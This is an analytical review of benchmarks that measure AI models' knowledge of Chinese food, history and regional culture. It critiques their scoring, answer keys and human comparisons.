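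Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Adaptation of Menus*, collected 4,275 dish names in Chinese and English from Chinese restaurants in Britain. Two professional translators judged that just over half contained something specific to Chinese culture, and sorted those names by how figurative they were:

- 1,658 were concrete, like the Cantonese name for sweet and sour pork, which has a standard English equivalent;
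- 494 were partly figurative, like "water-boiled fish", which is fish poached and served with plenty of chili oil;
- 120 were wholly figurative, like "ants climbing a tree", in which the ants are minced pork and the tree is vermicelli.

The most elaborate example is "Buddha jumps over the wall", a name that implies the dish smells good enough to tempt a vegetarian. On an English menu it may appear as "steamed abalone with fish maw in chicken broth". Zhang and colleagues accept two translations of water-boiled fish, one of which is "Sichuan-style boiled fish". That translation helps a diner, but it would reveal the answer in a test that asks where the dish comes from.

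The problem may also affect the ingredient test. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3 did best when the whole question was in English, whichever country the dish came from, and worse when only the dish's name was in another language. They attribute English's advantage to the amount of English in the training data. That is probably the main reason, but some English names also describe what is in the dish.

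### Recognizing a dish and saying where it comes from

By 2025, leading models could recognize common Chinese dishes fairly easily. *TCC-Bench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with pictures from eight areas of traditional Chinese culture, and all three commercial models scored highest on food. GPT-4o got 90.9% of the food questions right in Chinese, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash got 93.9%. Their scores on traditional astronomy were 42.4% and 59.7%.

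CulturalMenuBench, from September 2026, tests whether models that do this well can also say which regional cuisine a dish belongs to. Its recipes come from MeishiChina, a website where people post recipes with a photograph of each step. Of the benchmark's 587 dishes, 200 are Chinese. The other 387 come from nine other countries, but the recipes are Chinese users' versions of them.

In the standard four-option questions, a model matches one part of a recipe to another. It might be given a finished dish and choose its name or ingredients, or be given the cooking steps and choose the photograph of the result. Leading models got 94% to 97% of these right. They also made some use of the step photographs. When Zeng and colleagues showed only the first photograph from each set of steps, three models' scores fell by 6 to 12 points on the questions that used steps and by at most one point on the others.

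Each regional question shows a model one of 189 Chinese dishes, either finished or as a series of steps, and gives four regional cuisines to choose from, out of a set of 16. Another version gives only the dish's name, from which Zeng and colleagues removed words that gave away the region. For example, "Sichuan snack red-oil wontons" became "red-oil wontons".

| Model | Standard matching | Region from finished dish | Region from cooking steps | Region from name |
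|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.8% | 58.2% | 48.1% | 69.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96.2% | 60.3% | 51.9% | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.7% | 59.8% | 52.4% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 95.1% | 51.3% | 37.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 96.6% | 48.1% | 49.7% | not tested |

Kimi's standard score is from the slightly older K2.5. Claude and Kimi tied for the best result in the main comparison, scoring 56.1% across both kinds of photograph. GPT-5 reached 57.1% in a separate run with more reasoning. After correction for guessing, a score of 56.1% means the model could place about 41% of the dishes.

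Four of the five models in the table did worse with the step photographs than with a picture of the finished dish. The steps were supposed to help, since a regional cuisine is partly a set of techniques. The same models had used the steps well enough to match one part of a recipe to another, so either they couldn't connect a technique to a region or the steps didn't show anything regional, since chopping and frying look much the same everywhere.

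Zeng and colleagues conclude that models have the knowledge but can't apply it when they start from an image. They point out that scores fell by 40 to 50 points while the format stayed the same, and that models scored 7 to 18 points higher when given the dish's name instead of its picture. Telling models to reason step by step, starting by identifying the dish, added only a point or two. Giving them the name along with the picture raised scores by about 10 to 14 points, but no higher than scores with the name alone.

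A small trial with 50 dishes from an Italian recipe website showed a similar pattern. Four models recognized 92% to 98% of the dishes but chose the right Italian region for only 56% to 80%. So the drop isn't limited to China or to one website.

### How hard are the wrong answers?

Multiple-choice questions with the same format can differ in difficulty because some wrong options are easier to rule out. Recognizing a dish is easy if the other three names belong to food that looks quite different. *DiningBench* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes this much harder by giving each question eight options, all from the same section of the same restaurant's menu. Its dishes come from the Chinese delivery and review platform Meituan, and about two thirds of them are Chinese. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, named 81.8% of the dishes correctly. GPT-5 named 70.2% correctly, compared with its score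 of 96.8% on CulturalMenuBench's standard questions.

The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the photographs are different and blind guessing would score 12.5% with eight options instead of 25% with four. Gemini models also picked which wrong answers to include and screened the questions, which could have raised or lowered Gemini's own score. Even so, the score in the high nineties is clearly due in part to easy alternatives, and part of the 40-to-50-point fall comes from how high that first score was.

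The answer options can even change which task looks harder. In *WORLDCUISINES* (Winata, Hudi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o picked the right name for 88% of dishes from around the world and the right place for 67%, a gap about half the size of CulturalMenuBench's. Without options, it got the place right 37% of the time and the name only 22%. There are far more dish names than places, and free answers that name a dish are marked strictly. GPT-4o had the same knowledge of food in both versions, so the reversal came from the form of the question.

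Models scored 10 to 24 points lower on CulturalMenuBench's yes-or-no version than on its standard four-option questions. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 81.4%, while five people scored 86.9% on a sample of 350 questions. Zeng and colleagues see the drop as more evidence that models can't apply what they know without options to compare. But four of the ten yes-or-no question types ask about cuisines, such as whether two dishes belong to the same one, and the four-option questions include nothing of the kind. GPT-5.1 scored only 57.8% at judging whether two finished dishes shared a cuisine, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Some of the drop must therefore come from this harder material.

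### Do models confuse related cuisines?

A person who knows a little about Chinese cooking might mistake a Hunan dish for a Sichuan one, since both cuisines use a lot of chili, but probably wouldn't mistake it for a Cantonese one. Zeng and colleagues looked for this pattern in the models' errors. They grouped the 16 cuisines into five families, such as Sichuan with Hunan and Guizhou, or Cantonese with Fujian, Hakka and Taiwanese, and counted how often a wrong answer was in the same family as the correct one.

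Zeng and colleagues calculate that a model guessing at random would still choose the right family in 18.1% of its mistakes. Across 11 models and settings, the actual rate ranged from 9.8% to 22.4%. Nine of the 11 rates were not statistically different from 18.1%, and the other two were lower. They conclude that the mistakes look like guesses and that models rely on how a dish looks, not on which cuisines are related.

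This depends on the 18.1%, but Zeng and colleagues give two inconsistent descriptions of the wrong options. One is that the options come at random from the other 15 cuisines. Two of those 15 are related to Sichuan cuisine, for example, and three are related to Cantonese. Averaged over all 189 dishes, about 17.5% of the wrong options would then belong to the right family, which is close to 18.1%. The other description is that every question includes at least one wrong option from the same family. If so, a model choosing at random among the three wrong options would pick a related cuisine about a third of the time. All 11 results would then be well below chance, which would suggest that the models were avoiding the related cuisine rather than guessing.

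Even if 18.1% is right, a model that makes random mistakes may still know something about regional food. Suppose it has memorized the regions of 80 dishes and guesses the other 109. Its mistakes will look random because they all come from the guesses. The test can show that a model has no general idea of what makes a cuisine Cantonese, which fits the view that models mostly recall facts about particular dishes.

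Differences in accuracy between cuisines are further evidence that models go by appearance. On average across the 11 models and settings, they placed 78.4% of Sichuan dishes correctly, 29.5% of Shandong dishes and 18.8% of Anhui dishes. Sichuan food is often bright red with chili oil, while Shandong and Anhui dishes tend to look plainer.

The Anhui figure is based on only seven dishes, so by Miller's formula its margin of error is nearly 30 points either way. Testing more models on the same seven dishes doesn't make the dishes a better sample of Anhui cooking. Shandong has 32 dishes and Sichuan 21, and the gap of almost 50 points between their figures is too large to be chance.

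That gap could also arise because models choose Sichuan whenever they are unsure, perhaps because it is the best known of the cuisines. They would then get most Sichuan dishes right even if they made little use of the image, and they would do worse than chance on cuisines they rarely choose. If a dish looks too plain to identify, a model should guess and score about 25%. Models scored 18.8% on Anhui dishes, so unless that is bad luck, they must be favoring other answers. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to count how often models choose Sichuan when it is wrong.

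None of the 2024 models tested in FoodieQA did especially well on multi-image questions about Sichuan dishes, although there are presumably more pictures of these dishes online than of most Chinese food. The questions were mostly about ingredients, taste and cooking, so a model may be able to use chili oil to identify where a dish comes from without being able to work out much else about it.

### Can anyone tell the region from a photograph?

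Zeng and colleagues' conclusion depends on the photograph containing enough information to identify the region, which it often doesn't. In one TCC-Bench question, the model has to match a photograph of braised pork to Sichuan, Guangdong, Zhejiang or Hunan. GPT-4o recognized the braised pork, likened it to Dongpo pork, a specialty of Hangzhou in Zhejiang, and chose Zhejiang. The answer key lists Guangdong. Xu and colleagues class this as a reasoning error, on the grounds that GPT-4o inferred too much from the picture. But people braise pork like this all over China, and Hunan has a famous version of its own, so it is hard to see what reasoning would have led from the photograph to Guangdong.

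Zeng and colleagues gave 100 of the regional questions to four specialists in different parts of China and one general food critic. The five scored between 55% and 65%, averaging 61.2%. On the finished dishes alone, Claude scored 60.3% and Kimi 59.8%, so the best models were about as good as one knowledgeable person.

Zeng and colleagues compare the models' 56.1% accuracy with 69.0% for a majority vote of five people, and report that models trail people by 12.9 points. The vote combines the knowledge of all five, including specialists in four different regions, so comparing it with a single model is unfair. The gap with the average person is about five points, and with only 100 questions in the human test, it could easily be zero.

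The five people also disagreed a lot on the regional questions. Their agreement was 0.634, compared with 0.946 among the five people who took the yes-or-no questions. Zeng and colleagues say the lower figure reflects "inherent subjectivity". If so, a perfect score isn't a sensible target, and some of a model's apparent failures come from uncertainty that specialists share.

On this reading, models do better with a dish's name than with its picture because the name contains more information. Two plates of braised pork can look identical, but if one is labelled Dongpo pork, anyone who knows the dish can place it in Zhejiang. This would also explain why a name plus a picture is no better than a name alone, since the picture adds little about the region once the model knows which dish it is.

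Both explanations are probably partly right. In FoodieQA, Yi-VL-34B knew facts about food that it couldn't recall from a photograph, and newer models may have the same trouble with regions. But missing information would produce most of CulturalMenuBench's results even if models applied what they know. It also explains why people did so badly, which a failure to apply knowledge doesn't. The 40-to-50-point fall is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge models have but can't use. The 7 to 18 points they gain when given the dish's name are a better upper limit.

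One useful further experiment would be to give people the dish names without the pictures. If their scores rose as much as the models' did, the difficulty would lie in the photographs. Another would be to have models name each dish from its photograph, without options, before choosing its region. A model that correctly writes "Dongpo pork" and then chooses Shandong has failed to apply something it knows, provided it gets the region right when given the name. If it writes only "braised pork", it has identified everything the photograph shows.

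Even when given the name, the models got about three in ten dishes wrong. Some of these errors will come from gaps in their knowledge, and some may come from disputes about which cuisine a dish belongs to. The cuisine labels came from the recipe website, and Zeng and colleagues corrected 11 labels and removed 25 wrongly labeled items. One was "Mexican bread", a Chinese bakery product that the website had filed under Mexico.

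### Taste, occasions, manners and change

FoodieQA has 117 text questions on flavor and 50 multi-image questions on taste, but their answers are phrases like "spicy" or "fresh and tasty", which a model can learn from a description or infer from a red sauce. Even so, Li and colleagues found that models were generally better on cooking methods and ingredients than on taste. *FoodSense* (2026) reports that models that recognize food well still have limited success in predicting its taste, smell and texture from a picture. CulturalMenuBench has no questions about taste.

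These tests also cover little of what people do with food. Only 27 of FoodieQA's 403 multi-image questions concern eating habits, and one concerns history. None of CulturalMenuBench's tasks covers who eats a dish or when. At New Year, many Chinese families serve a whole fish and leave some of it uneaten, because the word for fish sounds like the word for surplus. A researcher could easily turn this custom into a multiple-choice question, but it would only test whether a model can recall the fact. It would be harder to test whether a model planning a New Year dinner for someone's parents-in-law would include the fish without a reminder.

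Manners are even harder to record in a table of facts. The host of a Chinese meal may keep putting food on a guest's plate. Whether the guest should accept, refuse once or leave a little at the end depends on the family and on how well they know each other, which a photograph of the food can't show.

The way researchers choose dishes also hides how cooking changes. Winata and colleagues note that food and culture change together and that new dishes grow out of older traditions. But FoodieQA's table records a region of origin for each dish, Zhou and colleagues dropped dishes with more than one country of origin, and Zeng and colleagues kept only dishes widely recognized as typical of their cuisine. These rules are sensible when each question needs one correct answer, but they exclude most of the food that has moved or mixed, such as a Chinese bun with a Mexican name. Restaurants all over China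 now serve Chongqing hotpot, and a child growing up in Beijing may have eaten it more often than mutton from a copper pot, but the only right answer to a question about its origin is still Chongqing.

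## History: from dating events to working as a historian

Spicy Chongqing hotpot can't be older than the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), because China had no chilies before then. A model that works this out has recalled two facts and compared their dates. Historians often do this too, but they also have to decide which sources to believe. Recalling a fact, placing several facts in time and weighing evidence are separate abilities, and a score for one may not predict the others well.

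DeepSeek-R1 answered 92.9% of CMMLU's Chinese history questions correctly, according to *Kongzi* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It scored 64.0% on CTM, a benchmark about dates, and a later version scored 26.9 out of 100 on ProHist-Bench, which tests historians' work. These scores alone don't show that the model is worse at dates or historians' work than at general history questions, because guessing earns 25% on CMMLU, while the other two tests mostly have free-text answers and strict marking.

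Yang and colleagues also give a question on which the sources differ. At the battle of Changban in 208, the warrior Zhao Yun is supposed to have carried his lord's infant son through enemy lines. The question is which of the warlord Cao Cao's generals chased him. The official history names nobody. In the novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, written more than a thousand years later, both Zhang He and Wen Pin go after him. The answer from DeepSeek's model was Wen Pin, followed by a note that the story is mostly literary invention. A grader with "Wen Pin" as the answer key would give credit for the name, but a historian would care more about the note.

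### Reading old documents

Most sources on imperial China are in classical Chinese, so historians also have to read it. *Can Large Language Model Comprehend Ancient Chinese?* (Zhang and Li, 2023) tests this with ACLUE, a set of 15 four-option multiple-choice tasks, such as choosing the second line of a couplet or the right place for the punctuation, which old texts lack. The best of eight models scored 37.4%, or about 17% after correcting for guessing. *C3BENCH* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2024) asks models to classify, punctuate and translate 10,000 classical sentences, pick out the names in them and identify the text each came from. Each of the 15 models tested averaged below 50 out of 100 and identified the source less than 30% of the time.

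A model may know about a battle from modern textbooks but be unable to read a Han dynasty account of it, or it may punctuate the account correctly without knowing whether the battle took place. *AC-EVAL* (Wei, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested both abilities with 3,245 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 scored 66.1% on general historical knowledge and 47.4% on long classical passages. ERNIE-Bot 4.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, scored 77.5% and 66.4%, so its lead was 11 points on history and 19 on reading. Training on old texts didn't reliably help with either. A version of Alibaba's Qwen-7B with extra training on them scored slightly lower than the original on historical knowledge and 14 points lower on long passages.

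### A plate of chilies

*Benchmarking Temporal Reasoning and Alignment Across Chinese Dynasties* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTM, short for Chinese Time Reasoning. The researchers listed over 4,700 people, places, stories, ingredients and traditional arts and recorded the period each belongs to. Most are places (2,907) or people (1,652), and only 49 are ingredients. A language model then wrote 8,750 questions about them, guided by examples from the researchers.

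One question describes a film scene and asks for the historical mistakes. Li Bai is composing his poem "Bring in the Wine" while another poet, Bai Juyi, recites beside him. There is a plate of chilies on the table, and a musician is playing the guqin, a seven-stringed zither. To answer, a model has to date all four:

- Li Bai lived from 701 to 762 and Bai Juyi was born in 772, so they can't be in the same room.
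- The guqin is older than the Qin dynasty, so it can stay.
- Chilies reached China under the Ming, at least 600 years after Li Bai's death, so they have to go.

The error about the poets is harder to catch because both lived under the Tang, and a model that knows only their dynasty will miss it. Knowing the dynasty is enough to catch the error about the chilies, and so is knowing that chilies come from the Americas. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern across the benchmark, where models scored lower when the things in a question were closer together in time.

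Other questions involve a single date. In one, a time traveler hears a market trader call chilies a new food and has to guess the dynasty. Some ask for a chronological order, for example of Li Bai, Bai Juyi, chilies, the guqin, pomegranates and the ancient poet Qu Yuan. A random guess at the order of those six has a 1 in 720 chance of being right. The hardest questions ask for the number of years between events, which requires exact dates. DeepSeek-R1 got 24.4% of these right and GPT-4o 15.4%.

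GPT-4o marked the answers, although it was also one of the models tested. It gave credit only if an answer included every point in the reference answer. On yes-or-no questions, the reason had to match too. GPT-4o scored 48.1% overall, well below DeepSeek-R1's 64.0%, so any bias towards its own answers wasn't enough to put it first. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier.

### More dates, more mistakes

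Scores fell as the models had to date more things. Of the three models in this table, only Qwen2.5-72B was instructed to reason step by step, though DeepSeek-R1 always reasons before answering.

| Things to date | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 69.0% | 70.8% |
| 2 | 51.1% | 57.2% | 67.1% |
| 3 | 44.8% | 49.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 or more | 26.1% | 32.5% | 45.5% |

DeepSeek-R1's fall from 70.8% to 45.5% looks like trouble combining dates, but some fall is unavoidable, as with CCMOR's chained questions. If the model dated each thing correctly 70.8% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get

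0.708 × 0.708 × 0.708 × 0.708 = 25%

of the four-item questions right. It did much better than that. Some mistakes do no harm, since a date can be fifty years out and leave the order unchanged, and the single-item questions may involve more obscure places.

The comparison with Qwen2.5-72B is more informative. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-72B were almost level on questions about one thing, but DeepSeek-R1 led by 10 to 13 points on questions about two or more. It was probably better at using dates, rather than at recalling many more of them. CMMLU's history questions did not show this difference, because the two models were almost level there too, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring 91.0%.

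The difficulty of a question doesn't depend only on the number of things to date, though. CTM also has 250 long film scripts, each with 4 to 15 things to date, and DeepSeek-R1 found the mistakes in 72.4% of them, slightly better than its score on questions about one thing. It may be easier for a model to detect a famous person in the wrong century than to put six things in order.

Step-by-step instructions raised GPT-4o's overall score from 48.1% to 54.2% but lowered its score on the long scripts from 53.6% to 31.6%. The instructions also asked for brief reasons, so GPT-4o may have left out mistakes it had found. Adding search results, in the form of titles and summaries of ten web pages, raised its score by only about a point, compared with 22 points on Chinese SimpleQA. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 3.2 points, but they count from 46.2% instead of the 48.1% in their main results.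 The gain may be small because a search on a question about four things rarely finds the dates of all four.

### When the answer key gets history wrong

One of the long scripts illustrates the risk of having a model write history questions. In it, Cao Cao, who lived from 155 to 220, entertains guests at a restaurant in Luoyang. The reference answer correctly rejects two Tang poets and a plate of strawberries, which reached China under the Qing. It also rejects the historian Ban Gu, but on the grounds that he would have been an old man by then. Ban Gu died in 92, which was 63 years before Cao Cao was born. Another guest, the astronomer Zhang Heng, appears as a trader. The explanation covers only his job, although he died in 139, also before Cao Cao was born.

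Other sample answers are open to dispute. One question is whether the Song poet Su Shi, who came from what is now Sichuan, ate spicy food. The reference answer is no, because chilies arrived later. But Song cooks had ginger and Sichuan peppercorns, so a model that answers yes for that reason would be marked wrong despite giving a better answer. Another question requires adding the years from Qu Yuan's death in 278 BCE to Li Bai's birth in 701 and the years from then to Su Shi's birth in 1037. The reference answer is "about 1,315", which is a year too many because there was no year zero.

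A few samples can't show how common such errors are among 8,750 questions. These errors matter more as models improve, because a model that answers nearly everything correctly will lose most of its remaining points to mistakes in the answer key.

### Fruit in order of age

CTM also includes 60 rounds of a cooperative game. Each player, a copy of the same model, gets one person or thing from history and has to hint at its age without naming it or its dynasty. If the theme is fruit, for example, a smaller fruit means an earlier dynasty. The players then use each other's hints to work out their places in chronological order, and they win if everyone is right within eight attempts.

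GPT-4o won 80% of games with three players, 30% with four and 10% with five. Wang and colleagues conclude that aligning things in time is very hard for models, but the sample game suggests another reason for the low scores. The players had Qu Yuan, Li Bai and Su Shi, and chose a blueberry, an orange and a peach, in the right order of dynasties. The first attempt failed because an orange and a peach are about the same size, and two players claimed second place. They won the next round with a bookmark, a dictionary and an encyclopedia. They had the chronology right both times, so the game tests coordination at least as much as chronology.

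### Four hundred questions on the examinations

Historians wrote the questions in ProHist-Bench, while a model wrote those in CTM. The ProHist-Bench answers were therefore less likely to be online beforehand than those of the 2018 competition quiz, though the benchmark is now public. Neither CTM nor ProHist-Bench covers much after the end of the empire in 1912, so both leave out the most politically sensitive history.

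Of the 400 questions, 90 require a model to explain a term, 150 to set out facts, 120 to compare or argue, and 40 to write an examination essay. Each question has its own rubric, and the rubrics contain 10,891 criteria in all. After reading models' answers, the historians revised the criteria for all the questions except the essays.

One question is what *zhujuan*, or "vermilion papers", were. From the Song dynasty on, clerks copied each candidate's answers in red ink, and the examiners saw only the copy. A model earns 3 points for explaining this and 3 more for saying that the purpose was to prevent favoritism by examiners. The score is the points earned, minus any penalties, divided by the points available.

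Suppose the rubric has 50 points. A short answer that defines the term (2 points) and gives those two facts (6 points) scores 8/50, or 16%, without a single mistake. A longer answer that adds eight more facts from the list at 3 points each, but gets the modern date of a reign year wrong and loses 3, scores

(8 + 24 − 3) / 50 = 58%

so a model can do much better by writing more, even if it gets something wrong.

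Gao and colleagues tested 18 models, the newest from late 2025. The scores in this table exclude the essays. The last two columns give the share of criteria each model met for facts and for reasoning from evidence.

| Model | Score | Score with professional prompt | Facts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 28.1 | 34.7 | 25% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (later version) | 26.9 | 26.6 | 24% | 28% |
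| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7 | 31.0 | 26% | 27% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.8 | 36.1 | 21% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0 | 26.0 | 11% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1 | 15.7 | 10% | 17% |

The order at the top is uncertain because Gao and colleagues' more detailed breakdown gives Gemini 3 Pro an average of 29.3 instead of 26.7, which would put it first.

### Historians with and without their books

A score of 28 out of 100 is only slightly below what historians scored from memory, and even historians who can consult books cannot realistically be expected to score 100.

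| | Terms | Facts | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historians with books | 74.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35.6 | 39.6 | 27.3 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 31.2 | 36.9 | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Historians from memory | 35.0 | 22.0 | 31.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.4 | 21.9 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

The models' scores here differ from their main scores, probably because this comparison used fewer questions. On these questions, the two best models beat the historians who had no books, mostly by recalling more facts. The same happened on FoodieQA's text questions.

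Books raised the historians' scores by 39 points on terms, 30 on facts and 25 on reasoning, so a good part of their lead over the models comes from looking things up. The books helped most on the questions that need the least argument. No model worked under similar conditions, and giving models more passages from Chinese Wikipedia didn't help. When Gao and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro 100 passages instead of ten, its score fell from 27.4 to 25.5. A fairer comparison would give a model the same books as the historians.

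### What earns the points

A criterion for reasoning from evidence is worth 4 points and one for a fact only 3, but there are 6,452 criteria for facts, 59% of the total, and only 732 for evidence. Going by the published counts and the standard points for each kind, a perfect set of answers outside the essays would earn 31,442 points. Facts account for

6,452 × 3 = 19,356 points, or 62%

while reasoning from evidence, comparing periods and bringing together scholars' views account for

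(732 × 4) + (173 × 3) + (97 × 5) = 3,932 points, or 13%

The overall score is therefore mainly a measure of how many of the historians' facts a model mentions.

Even the 13% includes some recall. Each criterion for bringing together scholars' views is worth 5 points, the most of any outside the essays. One question asks what scholars have said about the examinations and the social changes between the Tang and the Song. A model gets 5 points for recalling that the Japanese historian Naitō Konan proposed a theory of a "Tang–Song transition" in the early 20th century and thought the examinations changed fundamentally in that period. Most models met no more than 12% of these criteria. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that models can't resolve conflicting records, but it shows more directly that the models didn't mention the scholars the rubric lists.

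Gao and colleagues also conclude that models are excellent at retrieving facts but fall well behind experts in putting evidence together. This doesn't fit the results very well, because every model in the table above met a higher share of the evidence criteria than of the fact criteria. For Qwen3-235B, the difference was 13 points. The fact scores may be lower simply because the facts are more obscure, since a criterion can require the exact name of a punishment or office, but then the fact criteria would also be testing specialist memory.

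The differences between dynasties support the same conclusion. The best models did well on the Tang, Song and Ming, but scores dropped for the Liao and Jin, northern dynasties with fewer surviving records. A model has presumably read less about these, and it can't work out a regulation it doesn't know by reasoning alone.

Testing how well a model weighs evidence would require a different kind of question. Researchers could give the model two records that disagree about, say, how many candidates passed in a certain year, and identify each record's author and date. The model would have to choose the more credible record and explain the choice. The question would supply all the facts, so the model couldn't use memorized ones to compensate for poor judgment.

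### The same model with a better prompt

The low scores may also come from short answers, though Gao and colleagues didn't test this. The rubrics average 27 criteria, and a short answer will miss most of them. The leading models rarely received penalties, so they lost points mostly by leaving things out.

The results with different instructions support this explanation. Under the "professional" prompt, models had to cover what happened, why, when, where, how and who was involved, and describe any scholarly disagreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score doubled from 13.0 to 26.0. The prompt contained no history, so Claude must have known much more than its first answers showed. Kimi K2 went from sixth place to first. DeepSeek-R1 didn't gain at all, perhaps because it was already writing that kind of answer.

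The prompt also narrowed some of the gaps between Chinese and American models. Claude was about 14 points behind DeepSeek-R1 without it and less than one point behind with it. GPT-5.2 gained only about five points and stayed well behind, so either it had less information about the examinations or it needed a different prompt.

Researchers could ask a model directly for each fact it left out, as CHARM's memory questions do, to tell whether it didn't know the fact or was just being brief. If Claude left out the red ink but could explain it when asked, it knew the fact and its answer was too short, though many users would prefer a short answer.

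### A model as examiner

DeepSeek-R1, the judge, may give higher scores to answers that resemble its own, and a later version of the same model ranked near the top. The check against the historians' marks covered only 50 answers, too few to rule out a modest bias of this kind.

Yang and colleagues' results show that scores can depend heavily on the choice of judge. They trained two small models, both called Kongzi, on Chinese historical texts and had three other models rate the answers to 300 history questions. For historical accuracy, GPT-4o gave the larger Kongzi 58 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 gave it 80 and Qwen-Max gave it 56. All three judges ranked it first, but GPT-4o ranked the smaller Kongzi second of eight models and Gemini ranked it seventh. ProHist-Bench leaves less room for subjective judgment, because its judge answers yes or no on specific criteria instead of giving an overall rating.

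Specific criteria don't help much with invented sources, though. The judge, DeepSeek-R1, can tell whether an answer mentions red ink just by reading it, but spotting a fake quotation from a Qing archive requires knowledge of the archive or a way to check it, and the model's later version scored only 26.9 on these same questions. The leading models may therefore have received few penalties because they made few mistakes, or because the judge missed them. Historians could find out which by checking the references in a sample of answers.

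### Would the essay have passed?

The essay questions produced by far the highest scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 87.1 on them, compared with 17.7 on the rest of the benchmark. Each essay must follow the "eight-legged" form, with set opening sections and a passage in the voice of a sage. The model must also use the Roman alphabet in place of certain characters, including those in the names of Qing emperors and in Confucius's given name.

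An essay loses 60 points for breaking an examination rule, because a real candidate could be disqualified for using an emperor's name. An essay that would otherwise earn 95 points out of 100 scores 35 if it contains one forbidden character. Qwen3-235B, which did best on the other questions, got zero on at least one essay for breaking the rules.

Models score well on the essays partly because the criteria mostly cover form and style, and models are good at following detailed rules. The 87 for essays and the 28 for the other questions are on different scales, so they don't show that models are three times better at writing like a candidate than at explaining the examinations.

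A sample question from Gao and colleagues contains the kind of error for which a model would lose 3 points. It sets the essay in the 46th year of the Qianlong emperor's reign and gives the year as 1749. The reign's first year was 1736, so the 46th was 1781, and 1749 was the 14th. The mistake may be only in the English translation, and it wouldn't affect the marking of the essay. Qwen3-Max's score of 87.1 means that its essays mostly kept the rules of the time, but that wasn't enough to pass the exam, since most candidates in 1781 also kept them and nearly all failed.

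## Whose China the tests describe

Tests of present-day Chinese culture usually focus on the mainland. CHARM's Chinese questions, C-Eval and CMMLU all draw mainly on mainland exams and websites. Tam, Pai and colleagues (2024), who introduced the Taiwanese test *TMMLU+*, point out that C-Eval and CMMLU concentrate on simplified characters and mainland culture. A model could do well on the three mainland-based tests while knowing little about Hong Kong or Taiwan, or about mainlanders whose first language isn't Mandarin.

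### A filter for what counts as Chinese

Few researchers write such limits down, but Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did in *Do LLMs Speak the User's Language?* Their test, PULSE, dates from November 2026 and is about which language a model should reply in when a bilingual user mixes two, not about cultural knowledge. For some of the questions, they had GPT-5.5 choose 100 facts about Chinese culture from a public collection. They told the model to leave out anything specific to Hong Kong, Taiwan or Macau, and also "Cantonese-region culture" if an item was regional rather than broadly Chinese.

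A study might reasonably limit itself to one place. People call a taxi *chuzuche* on the mainland, *jichengche* in Taiwan and *diksi* in Hong Kong, and the three places have different laws, schools and television. A question about how to register a marriage or apply to university would need a different answer for each. If a test mixed them all and reported one score, nobody could tell which place's questions the model had answered correctly. It is better to state the limit openly, and a test about mixing Chinese with English has good reason to exclude Cantonese.

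But Guangdong is the only mainland region whose customs the instructions exclude by name. Jang and colleagues were also less strict about English-speaking culture, for which they combined facts from the United States, Britain and Canada.

### Five Chinese-speaking societies

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RegioZH*, did the opposite and gave each place its own questions. Their test, also from November 2026, has 2,607 questions, with 515 to 536 each from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Local people wrote them. A typical question quotes something a person might say and asks which replies show that the listener understood it, or which show a misunderstanding:

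- Mainland China: a livestream salesman has "planted grass" in a friend, which means he made her want to buy things.
- Taiwan: Old Zhang is obsessed with "dry swimming", which is mahjong.
- Hong Kong: a parent says that their son was lucky in the draw for St. Paul's Co-Ed, and one reply confuses it with another school.
- Singapore: the *karung guni* man is here. He collects old household goods, but one reply assumes that he sells snacks.
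- Malaysia: an important document should go by "protect-home letter", or registered mail.

Nearly all the questions have four options, and more than one can be right. A model gets credit only for choosing exactly the right set, so random guessing would score under 7%.

| Place | Average of 11 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 60.9% | 81.9% | 77.6% | 83.4% |
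| Mainland China | 58.1% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 85.6% |
| Malaysia | 54.2% | 73.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% |
| Hong Kong | 39.4% | 80.8% | 61.5% | 81.5% |
| Singapore | 31.5% | 42.7% | 57.7% | 79.5% |

The human scores look low for questions about everyday speech, but exact matching is strict. A person who judges each option correctly 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all four right

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 81%

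of the time. By the same reasoning, 60.9% for Taiwan corresponds to judging about 88% of single options correctly, and 31.5% for Singapore to about 75%. The gap of 29 points between them is then a gap of about 13 points per option.

The number of right answers per question also differs from place to place. Zheng and colleagues reweighted the results so that every place had the same mix of questions with one, two and three right answers. Singapore rose to 39.7% and Hong Kong fell to 35.2%, which put Hong Kong last. The calculation starts from 45.3% for Hong Kong, not the 39.4% in the main results, so the size of its fall is uncertain. The other three places stayed between 56% and 59%. Models do worse on Hong Kong and Singapore, but which of the two is harder for them depends on how the scores are calculated.

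Models also differ from one another more than the averages show. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as people on the Taiwan and Hong Kong questions. It scored 19 points higher than GPT-5.1 on the Hong Kong questions but 15 points lower on the Singapore ones, and both gaps are far outside the margin of error. The Hong Kong questions are mostly in written Cantonese, while the Singapore ones mix in English, Malay and Hokkien, so each model may have done better where its training data included more text in the languages involved.

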